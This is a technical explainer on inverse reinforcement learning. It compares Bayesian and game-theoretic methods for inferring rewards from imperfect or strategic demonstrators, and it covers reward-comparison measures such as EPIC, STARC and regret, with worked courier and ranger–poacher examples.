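# Learning rewards from imperfect or strategic demonstrators: Bayesian and game-theoretic inverse reinforcement learning compared

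## What does a learner assume when it infers a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score for each thing that can happen, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, a *learner* instead observes a *demonstrator*, which may be a person, an animal or another machine, and estimates the reward that would explain its behaviour. The demonstrator's own reward is the *true reward*, and the learner's estimate of it is the *recovered reward*.

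Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave it its first formal treatment two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two motives: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward from which reinforcement learning can build an agent that behaves successfully. The second motive is practical, because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging into heavy traffic. A designer would need much trial and error to balance matching the traffic's speed against leaving a safe gap, but recordings of real drivers already contain that balance. The same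 survey lists a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot, systems that predict taxi routes, and a robot that learned the preferences of a patrol to slip past it.

Every IRL method needs a *behaviour model*, an assumption about how a demonstrator's reward leads to its actions, because the same action can have several causes. A driver who brakes early may value safety, may have misjudged the distance, or may be signalling to the car behind. A demonstrator that misjudges distances is *suboptimal*, meaning that its behaviour does not maximise its own reward. One that brakes as a signal is *strategic*, meaning that it chooses its actions based on how it expects others to respond.

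### States, actions and values

Most IRL methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent receives a reward r(s, a, s') for taking action a in state s and arriving in s', and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

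Most of what follows uses one small example. A courier stands at a fork with a parcel. One path crosses a muddy field and reaches the house in a single step. The other leads in one step to a bridge, where the courier can go on to the house or turn back to the fork. The reward is 10 for delivery, −4 for crossing the mud, and 0 for every other step. Once at the house, the courier stays there and receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

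The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and then follows the policy. Q\*(s, a) is the action value when the agent acts optimally after the first step. For the courier, the field has an action value of 10 − 4 = 6 and the bridge path has 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the bridge, going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An optimal courier therefore goes by the bridge and does not turn back.

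In the inverse problem, the learner has the states, the actions, usually the transitions, and a record of what the demonstrator did, but not the reward. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator was optimal and looked for rewards that would make its behaviour optimal. They found that many rewards do this for any given policy, a problem they called degeneracy. Even a reward of zero everywhere qualifies, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

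To narrow the search, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, so only the weights are unknown. The courier's features are delivery, with weight 10, and mud, with weight −4. To find a policy's value, we multiply each weight by the policy's *expected feature count*, the expected discounted number of times that feature occurs, and add the results. The bridge path has a delivery count of 0.9 and a mud count of 0, so its value is again 9. If the reward has this form, a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts earns the same value as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, even if it never learns them.

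### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three standard behaviour models, and most IRL algorithms assume one of them.

In the *optimal* model, which Ng and Russell used, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q\*(s, a) in each state. The model does not predict how the demonstrator chooses between tied actions.

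Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so many methods allow for error. Under the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the demonstrator takes every action with some probability, and takes better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the demonstrator's choices follow value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best action. The probability of each choice depends only on β and the differences between action values. The model therefore assumes that people make a mistake less often when it loses more value, which is sometimes false.

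The third model, *maximum causal entropy*, builds the randomness into what the demonstrator is trying to achieve. It maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability:

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)))]

Here H is the Shannon entropy of the policy in a state, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight of the bonus. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann model, with 1/α in place of β, but with a "soft" action value in place of Q\*:

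Q_soft(s, a) = E[r + γ α log Σₐ′ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′)/α)]

Skalse and Abate suggest that a preference for policies that still work under some randomness can be interpreted as bounded rationality. A traveller who sometimes misses connections may sensibly choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with changes, and such a preference roughly captures that choice.

The two noisy models are easy to confuse, and on the courier's problem they do come out close together.

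| Behaviour model | Chooses the bridge path at the fork | Goes on to the house from the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 95% | 87% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 | 82% | 72% |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 96% | 85% |

The Boltzmann courier rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, even though it will still make errors. The entropy-maximising courier counts its later randomness as a benefit. It therefore finds turning back at the bridge slightly more attractive than the Boltzmann courier does, because turning back leads to another fork where it can choose again.

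The choice of model strongly affects the recovered reward. Suppose the learner knows everything about the courier except its penalty for mud, and on ten mornings sees it choose the bridge path nine times and the field once. An optimal courier would take both paths only if they had equal value, so the penalty must be 1. If the courier is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, odds of nine to one imply a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, between the two action values, and the best-fitting penalty is 3.2. With β = 0.5, the gap doubles and the penalty becomes 5.4. All three answers fit the ten mornings, and more mornings in the same proportion would not distinguish them.

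### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of settling on one. The *prior* is the distribution before the learner sees any behaviour, and it can include background knowledge, such as that couriers usually dislike mud. The behaviour model gives the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward were the true one. Weighting the prior by the likelihood gives the *posterior*, the distribution after the learner has taken the behaviour into account.

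Suppose the learner has two candidate rewards, one in which mud carries a penalty of 4 and one in which it carries none. If the learner models the courier as Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, seeing the courier take the bridge path once multiplies the odds in favour of the penalty by about three and a half. If it instead assumed that the courier always acts optimally, the same observation would rule out the no-penalty candidate, and seeing the courier cross the field the next day would rule out the other, leaving no candidates. Bayesian methods for imperfect demonstrators use a noisy likelihood mainly to avoid this.

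### Different rewards, same optimal behaviour

Some differences between rewards never show in optimal behaviour, whatever the environment. Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every action value by that number, so the best action does not change. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every action value by c/(1 − γ), which also leaves the best action unchanged. If the task can end, however, adding a constant can change which action is best. For example, if the courier's rewards stopped at the house and every step before that earned an extra 2, wandering between fork and bridge forever would be worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, more than the 12 for finishing the job from the bridge.

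A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a high Φ now earns a bonus, and leaving it incurs a penalty. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, with the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancelling the discounted −Φ(s₁) from the second, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on its actions. If the bridge has a potential of 5 and the other two states have 0, then stepping onto the bridge earns 4.5 instead of 0, and going from there to the house earns 5 instead of 10. Although the two rewards look quite different, the bridge path is still worth 9 at the fork and the field still 6. At the bridge, both action values have dropped by 5, to 5 and 3.1, so the gap between them is still 1.9.

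Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping and positive scaling always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may change it unless one assumes more about the environment. (Adding a constant is shaping with the same potential everywhere.) In a particular environment, other changes may preserve it too. For example, raising the penalty for mud from 4 to 400 is neither scaling nor shaping, but an optimal courier would still take the same route.

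Shaping the reward or adding a constant to it also leaves Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged, because neither changes the differences between action values within a state. Scaling the reward does change behaviour. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the courier's choices as doubling β, so a learner that knows neither the reward scale nor β cannot tell a courier who has strong preferences but chooses carelessly from one who has weak preferences but chooses carefully. How much ambiguity about the reward remains beyond these changes depends on the behaviour model.

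### When the demonstrator has company

A Markov decision process has one agent, and anyone else is part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman set out the alternative in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). In a *Markov game*, each player has its own set of actions and its own reward, and the next state and everyone's rewards depend on the actions all the players take simultaneously. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process. In a two-player *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game, the players' rewards can be related in any way, including complete agreement.

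Littman also showed that a player can be easy to beat if it learns as though its opponent were part of the environment. He trained players for a simple football game on a grid of twenty squares. Some used ordinary Q-learning, which leaves the opponent's choices out of its table of action values, and others used a version that maximised reward in the worst case. He then fixed each player's policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The worst-case players won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers, while the Q-learning players won none. Part of the reason is that Q-learning looks for a policy without randomness. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy of this kind, but in a game such as rock, paper, scissors, a predictable player may lose every time.

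For IRL, this means that behaviour no longer reflects the reward alone. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) uses wildlife protection as its example, and this is a much smaller version. A ranger and a poacher each choose between a northern and a southern site. If they choose different sites, the poacher gains 4 in the north or 2 in the south. If they choose the same site, the poacher gains nothing. The ranger loses whatever the poacher gains.

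A *best response* is a policy that earns a player as much as possible given what the others are doing. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so nobody gains by changing alone. Here, the ranger guards the north two-thirds of the time and the poacher goes south two-thirds of the time. A learner that left the ranger out of its model would infer from the poacher's many trips south that the south was the more valuable site, when it is worth half as much as the north.

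This literature also uses other kinds of equilibrium. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a common signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the *quantal response equilibrium* and fitted it to experimental data. In this equilibrium, every player chooses noisily according to expected reward and expects the others to do the same. With logit noise, the players are Boltzmann-rational, and the outcome approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks. If the ranger and poacher both have β = 1, the poacher goes north on about 47% of days, compared with a third in the Nash equilibrium.

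In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits to a policy first, taking into account how a follower will respond to it. Bergerault and colleagues model the follower as Boltzmann-rational, so its probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with that action's expected reward against the leader's policy. At β = 1, a poacher facing a ranger who divides her time equally goes north 73% of the time. If she guards the north nine days in ten, the figure drops to 20%. The poacher's reward is the same in both cases, and a learner given the ranger's policy can account for the difference in behaviour.

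### Three uses of "game-theoretic"

The term "game-theoretic" covers three different arrangements in IRL.

*Minimax apprenticeship learning* treats uncertainty about the reward as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the candidate reward under which that policy compares worst with the demonstrator's. The learner looks for the policy that does best in this worst case, which makes its choice cautious. The method doesn't require other agents in the actual situation or a demonstrator who knows game theory.

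In *equilibrium-based IRL*, the demonstrators play a game with each other while the learner observes from outside. The learner assumes that these agents, such as drivers at a junction or firms in a market, have reached an equilibrium. Its behaviour model is therefore a Nash or quantal response equilibrium instead of a single optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent.

The remaining arrangement is a game between the demonstrator and the learner. Traditional IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts in isolation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the best-known departure, the *assistance game*, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this cooperative game, a robot has to help a human, but only the human knows the objective. In a good solution, the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them as deliberate hints. Where interests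 conflict, a demonstrator has reason to mislead the learner. Bergerault and colleagues' repeated games also belong here, although their follower neither teaches nor deceives. The learner is the leader, and it varies its policy to see how the follower reacts.

Game theory and Bayesian inference can be used together. "Bayesian" describes how the learner represents its uncertainty, as a distribution over rewards, and leaves open which behaviour model supplies the likelihood. A learner that computes its likelihood from a quantal response equilibrium is doing both Bayesian and equilibrium-based IRL. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues likewise built a Bayesian model of a demonstrator who is teaching on purpose, and found that people who set out to show a task changed their behaviour as the model predicted.

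Minimax and Bayesian learners differ mainly in how they act on the evidence, and they can choose different actions even when they have seen the same behaviour. Suppose a learner has watched a courier who always takes the bridge path, and is now 90% confident that mud is harmless, perhaps because it started from a strong prior. Compared with the courier, it gains 1 by crossing the field if mud is harmless and loses 3 if mud carries a penalty of 4. A learner that maximises expected reward crosses the field, because the average gain is 0.6. A minimax learner takes the bridge, because it considers only the possible loss of 3. A learner can also combine the two approaches by dropping the rewards that its posterior makes very improbable and guarding against the worst of the rest.

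## How is a recovered reward judged?

Researchers judge a recovered reward by comparing it with the true reward, or by optimising a policy for it and measuring how much true reward that policy earns. Both checks require knowing the true reward, so they are rarely possible outside simulations and benchmarks. When the true reward is unknown, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests recovering the reward by several methods and putting more trust in an answer that many of them reach. Agreement can mislead, though, because methods that share a wrong model of the demonstrator's behaviour can all reach the same wrong reward.

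### Correlation and numerical error

The simplest measures treat each reward as a list of numbers, one for each step the agent could take. *Pearson correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the two lists come to a straight-line relationship. Adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

*Spearman correlation* compares only the rankings, so any change that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. This can hide serious errors. Suppose three outcomes are really worth 10, 9 and 0, and the learner estimates them at 10, 1 and 0. The order is right, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But if the learner must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, it will choose the coin toss, which is really worth 5 on average, over the middle outcome, which is really worth 9.

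*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) uses the normalised root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared difference between the recovered reward and the true reward, after the recovered reward is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect score is 0. Rescaling removes differences of scale and added constants, but it depends only on the lowest and highest values, so one bad estimate can shift all the others.

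Potential shaping affects all three measures, even though it never changes the optimal policy. Before delivery, the courier has four possible steps: across the field (reward 6), onto the bridge (0), from the bridge to the house (10) and from the bridge back to the fork (0). With the earlier potential of 5 at the bridge, the rewards become 6, 4.5, 5 and −5, and their Pearson correlation with the original rewards is 0.58. With a potential of 20, they become 6, 18, −10 and −20, and the correlation is −0.16. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the learner has the wrong reward or that it has a shaped version of the right one.

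Comparing total rewards over whole trajectories removes much of this problem, but the part of the shaping that depends on the starting state remains. Gleave and colleagues show that if starting states vary, shaping can move a distance based on these totals anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of their tests, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead adds a separate potential term to the recovered reward during learning to absorb the shaping, and correlates only the rest with the true reward.

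### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) so that two rewards have a distance of zero if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. The calculation first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here the researcher samples the states S and S' and the action A independently at random. If shaping gives state s a potential of 5, each reward for leaving s falls by 5, and so does their average. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The γR(s', A, S') term does the same for the potential of the next state, and the last term removes constants. The researcher then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which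 is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

EPIC compares rewards without using the environment's transition function, so it includes steps between states that can never follow one another. Gleave and colleagues see this as a strength, since a step that is impossible in training may be possible later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on such steps, which lie outside its training data.

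Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that use the transition function. Besides shaping and scaling, these distances ignore how a reward is spread over the possible next states, as long as its average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 4 in both has the same average as 8 in one and 0 in the other, so every policy keeps the same value. STARC distances also ignore rewards for impossible transitions.

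One of their standard forms uses the value function V of any fixed policy:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

This is how much better or worse an action is than following the fixed policy. If the courier's fixed policy is the bridge path, crossing the field scores −3, turning back scores −1.9, and the two steps along the path score 0. The original reward and both shaped versions give the same scores. To get the distance, the researcher divides each standardised reward by its overall size, which removes scale, and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and Abate use a version of this distance that runs from 0 to 1.

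### Measuring the policy

*Regret* is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the learner's policy. If a recovered reward sends the learner across the field, the regret is 9 − 6 = 3. Because regret depends on the scale of the reward, Skalse and colleagues compare it with the gap in true value between the best and worst policies. The worst courier wanders between the fork and the bridge forever and earns 0, so the gap is 9 and the regret from crossing the field is a third of it.

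In a game, a player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Bergerault and colleagues define the *Nash gap* as the largest regret of any player, so it is zero only in a Nash equilibrium. Some researchers add up the regrets instead.

*Exploitability* measures how much an opponent can gain by taking advantage of a policy. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for one player in a two-player zero-sum game, as how much more reward the opponent gets by best-responding than it would get at equilibrium. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses the term for the average amount the two players could gain by deviating.

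The ranger and poacher example shows how these measures differ. Suppose a learner wrongly infers that the two sites are equally valuable, so the ranger divides her time equally between them. If the poacher keeps to the equilibrium policy, she loses 4/3 a day on average wherever she goes, so her regret is 0. But a poacher who notices her mistake can go north every day and gain 2, so her exploitability is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. The Nash gap is also 2/3, because that is how much the poacher could gain by switching. The averaged version of exploitability is 1/3.

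In large games, finding an exact best response is often impractical. But once one player's policy is fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) therefore trains an opponent to exploit the policy, much as Littman trained challengers for his football players. If the opponent is poorly trained, the policy looks safer than it is.

*Stackelberg sub-optimality* is how much less reward a Stackelberg leader gets from its policy than from the best policy it could have committed to. If the poacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the ranger's best policy is to guard the north about 72% of the time, and she loses 1.3 a day. If she divides her time equally, she loses 1.7, so the Stackelberg sub-optimality of that policy is about 0.4. Bergerault and colleagues prefer this measure when the other players will adapt, because ordinary regret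 doesn't account for how those players react.

The *head-to-head win rate* is how often the learner's policy beats another policy. In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014), a player using a recovered reward faces one using the true reward in a simulated football game. A perfect learner wins about 50% of the games that don't end in a draw, because the two players are equally good. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* counts draws, so two equally good players may each win only 25% of their games. It also cites earlier football results as evidence that a reward's numerical error can be a misleading guide to how well a player does with it.

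### When accuracy and performance disagree

Suppose three actions have true rewards of 10, 9 and 0. Recovered reward A reverses the order of the first two, and recovered reward B reverses the order of the last two. In the table, the choice is a one-state problem, all actions count equally in the accuracy measures, and the true reward is also rescaled for the numerical error.

| Measure | Reward A: (9, 10, 0) | Reward B: (10, 0, 9) |
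|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.98 | −0.34 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normalised root mean squared error | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EPIC distance | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Regret with all three actions | 1 | 0 |
| Regret without the first action | 0 | 9 |

Reward A is much more accurate on every measure except Spearman correlation, which is the same for both rewards because each has one neighbouring pair swapped. But a learner using A takes the second action and loses 1, while a learner using B takes the best action. B's large errors are on actions that its policy never takes, so they don't affect its regret.

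If the first action is unavailable at deployment, the result reverses. A still leads the learner to the second action, which is now the best available and earns 9. B leads it to the third, which earns 0.

Reward accuracy and policy regret therefore cannot substitute for each other. A highly accurate reward can still put two good options in the wrong order, and a policy with no regret may come from a reward that is wrong about everything except which options are best. If the learner will act only in the environment where researchers tested it, its regret there is the measure that matters. Reward accuracy matters most when the environment changes, because the learner may then have to choose between options that its old policy never used.

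Gleave and colleagues found that a method can learn a good policy but a bad reward. They tested two versions of adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together, in a simulated maze where an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2, where higher is better. The policies produced by adversarial IRL did about as well, scoring −5.4 and −5.1. But new policies trained from scratch on the recovered rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze.

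These two rewards had EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one. Two rewards learned by other methods, one from reward labels and one from comparisons between trajectories, had distances of 0.04 and 0.07. New policies trained on these closer rewards did well, even in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

A distance between rewards can also miss errors if the sample of transitions is too narrow. In one test, a reward was correct everywhere except at a remote spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. With transitions from an agent moving at random, which rarely reached the spot, the EPIC distance was only 0.02, but a policy trained on this reward scored −30.4. With transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance was 0.40.

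### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of a policy that is optimal for the recovered reward. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance, so it falls to zero as the distance does. But it also contains a factor that depends on how well the sample covers the transitions the policies make. With a uniform sample from an environment of 100 states and 4 actions, this factor can be as high as 40,000, so the bound may be too loose to be useful unless the distance is tiny.

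Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger link for STARC. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and d the STARC distance between the true and recovered rewards. Suppose the learner switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂, and the recovered reward rates π₂ at least as highly. Then the loss of true value has an upper limit:

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

The constant U is the same for every pair of rewards in a given environment. A lower limit of the same form also holds, with a smaller constant L. For any pair of rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least L × (max J − min J) × d. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and any other distance with both limits must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

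"Worst-case regret" covers any switch that the recovered reward allows, including switches between poor policies or random mixtures. In the three-action example, reward A gives the first action the same value as a mixture of 90% second action and 10% third. Their true values are 10 and 8.1, so the worst-case regret is 1.9. Reward B gives the third action the same value as a mixture of 90% first action and 10% second, although the mixture's true value is 9.9 higher. A is therefore much better by this standard, which is consistent with its smaller distance. But B leads to the better choice when all three actions are available, so the theorem does not guarantee that the closer reward gives the better policy in a particular task.

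EPIC guarantees neither an upper nor a lower limit on regret when regret is measured as a share of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The upper limit that Gleave and colleagues proved grows with the size of the numbers in a reward, even if those numbers make almost no difference between policies. EPIC can also give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower limit on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good and even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

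STARC avoids this problem because the researcher calculates it for a specific environment, but its guarantee applies only to that environment. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment and be the maximum distance apart in another, even if the two environments' transition probabilities differ only slightly.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict regret in practice by comparing 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this time counting only the regret of optimal policies. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in large environments, where researchers have to work from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, probably because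 sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimated distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71, and the method still ranked all the test rewards in the expected order. The proofs cover a single agent with finitely many states and actions, and Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work.

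## How does Bayesian inference handle an imperfect demonstrator?

A Bayesian learner with a noisy behaviour model never has to discard a candidate reward because the demonstrator made a single mistake. How far each choice shifts its beliefs depends on how skilled it assumes the demonstrator is, and overestimating that skill can make it far too confident.

### From prior to posterior

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over the reward of each state. A learner with no other information can use a uniform prior between a minimum and a maximum value. If most states probably don't matter, a Gaussian or Laplace prior puts most of the probability near zero. For planning tasks, where a few goal states are worth a lot and the rest very little, they suggest a prior with a peak at each end of the range.

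A prior can also make related states likely to have similar rewards. In an adventure game, for example, a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure, so from then on, states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. In simulated games, a prior of this kind led to more accurate reward estimates than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

The likelihood rests on two assumptions. The demonstrator is trying to maximise its reward, and its policy doesn't change over time. This excludes a demonstrator that is still learning or is trying things out. Given the reward, each observed choice is then independent of the others, so the learner can multiply their Boltzmann probabilities:

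P(D | R) = Πₜ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q\*(sₜ, a′))

Here D is the record of states and actions, and the learner computes Q\* for each candidate reward R.

The prior times the likelihood gives the posterior up to a constant. To find the constant, the learner would have to add up this product over every possible reward, which is impractical with more than a few states. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. This is a random walk through the space of rewards, built so that the share of time it spends near each reward matches that reward's posterior probability. The walk needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two rewards, so the unknown constant cancels. Their version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

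1. Start at a random reward on a grid and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward on the grid.
3. Work out the current policy's action values under the proposed reward. If some action now beats the one the policy takes, update the policy, starting from the old one.
4. Move to the proposed reward if it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. A reward half as probable is accepted half the time.
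5. Repeat from step 2, and average the rewards visited.

The third step saves most of the computation. A small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy little or not at all, so the learner rarely has to solve the whole decision problem again.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had learned by Q-learning but stopped before its policy was optimal. The other planned over a slightly shorter horizon than it should have. With both, the Bayesian method's rewards were closer to the true ones and its policies lost less value. The short-sighted demonstrator's errors were systematic, which the Boltzmann model doesn't allow for. But they were mild compared with a bias such as hyperbolic discounting, which makes an agent reverse its plans as a reward comes near.

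### Acting on the average reward

A learner with a distribution over rewards still needs a single policy. It can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and find the optimal policy for that average. Ramachandran and Amir prove that no other policy has a higher expected value under the posterior.

The proof depends on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. Each state's weight is the expected discounted number of visits to it, which depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward. A policy's average value across the candidate rewards therefore equals its value under the average reward. For example, the learner that is 90% confident that mud is harmless, and assigns the other 10% to a penalty of 4, has an average penalty of 0.4. The field is then worth 9.6 and the bridge path 9, so the learner crosses the field, with the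 same expected gain of 0.6 as before.

This shortcut requires the learner to know the transition probabilities. If the learner is unsure about both the transitions and the reward, and the two uncertainties are related, multiplying their separate averages no longer gives the average of their product.

### Assumed skill and confidence

Suppose a demonstrator chooses repeatedly between two actions. The learner initially considers two rewards equally likely: (1, 0), where only the first action has value, and (0, 1), where only the second does. The demonstrator picks the first action three times in four.

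Under the Boltzmann model, each choice of the first action multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 0) by exp(β), and each choice of the second divides them by the same factor. Three choices of the first action and one of the second leave odds of exp(2β), or log-odds of 2β. The posterior probability of (1, 0) is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−2β)).

| Assumed β | Predicted share of mistakes | Posterior probability of (1, 0) |
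|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99995 |

Every row uses the same four choices. If the demonstrator's β is actually 1, a learner that assumes β = 5 calculates its chance of being wrong as about one in 22,000, when the correct figure is about one in eight.

This matters when the learner has a safer option. Suppose it can take a third action that the demonstrator didn't have and that is worth 0.95 under either reward. If the learner assumes β = 1, the three actions have average rewards of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.95, so it takes the safe action, even though that action isn't the best under either candidate reward. If it assumes β = 5, the first action has an average reward of almost 1, so it takes that one. If β is really 1, the average reward of this choice is 0.07 lower than that of the safe action.

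The denominator in the likelihood changes with the reward, but Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior treats it as a constant. This doesn't affect the comparison between (1, 0) and (0, 1), because both have the same denominator. But suppose the learner also considers (1, 1), under which the two actions are equally good. Without the denominator, (1, 1) scores exp(4β) and (1, 0) scores exp(3β), purely because (1, 1) has higher rewards. With the denominator, at β = 1, the four choices have a probability of 0.06 under (1, 1) and 0.11 under (1, 0).

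### Why choices cannot separate skill from scale

In the two-action example, the same choices also give the learner some information about β, but only because both candidate reward functions fix the gap between the actions at 1. With that gap, a demonstrator with β = 5 would make a mistake about once in 150 choices, so one mistake in four choices is evidence against β = 5.

If the gap can vary, the choices alone cannot determine β, because they depend only on β multiplied by the action values. Any β and gap whose product is ln 3, about 1.1, give the best fit to three choices in four. A gap of 1.1 with β = 1 therefore fits as well as a gap of 0.22 with β = 5. If the learner puts a prior on both quantities, only the prior can favour one of these pairs over another.

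If the learner knows from outside information that one option is worth exactly 1 more to the demonstrator than the alternative, it can infer β from how often the demonstrator chooses wrongly between them. It can then use β to measure the gaps in value between other options, provided the demonstrator is equally careful in every choice. Ramachandran and Amir instead fix β in advance.

The ambiguity also limits their guarantee for PolicyWalk. With a uniform prior and N states, they prove that the number of steps it needs grows roughly as N², as long as the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because the learner can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards mean noisier choices, so in a large environment the guarantee covers only a learner that treats each choice as almost random.

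### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach to noisy demonstrations. Their model assigns a probability to each whole path instead of each action. Many distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path beyond what those counts require. When every action has a predictable result, it has the form

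P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

where f(path) lists the feature counts along the path, w is the vector of reward weights, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximum causal entropy extends the idea to random transitions.

The learner finds the weights by comparing the observed feature counts with the ones its model predicts. If couriers cross mud on one morning in ten and the model predicts two in ten, the learner raises the penalty for mud and compares again. The weights that make the counts match also make the observed paths most probable.

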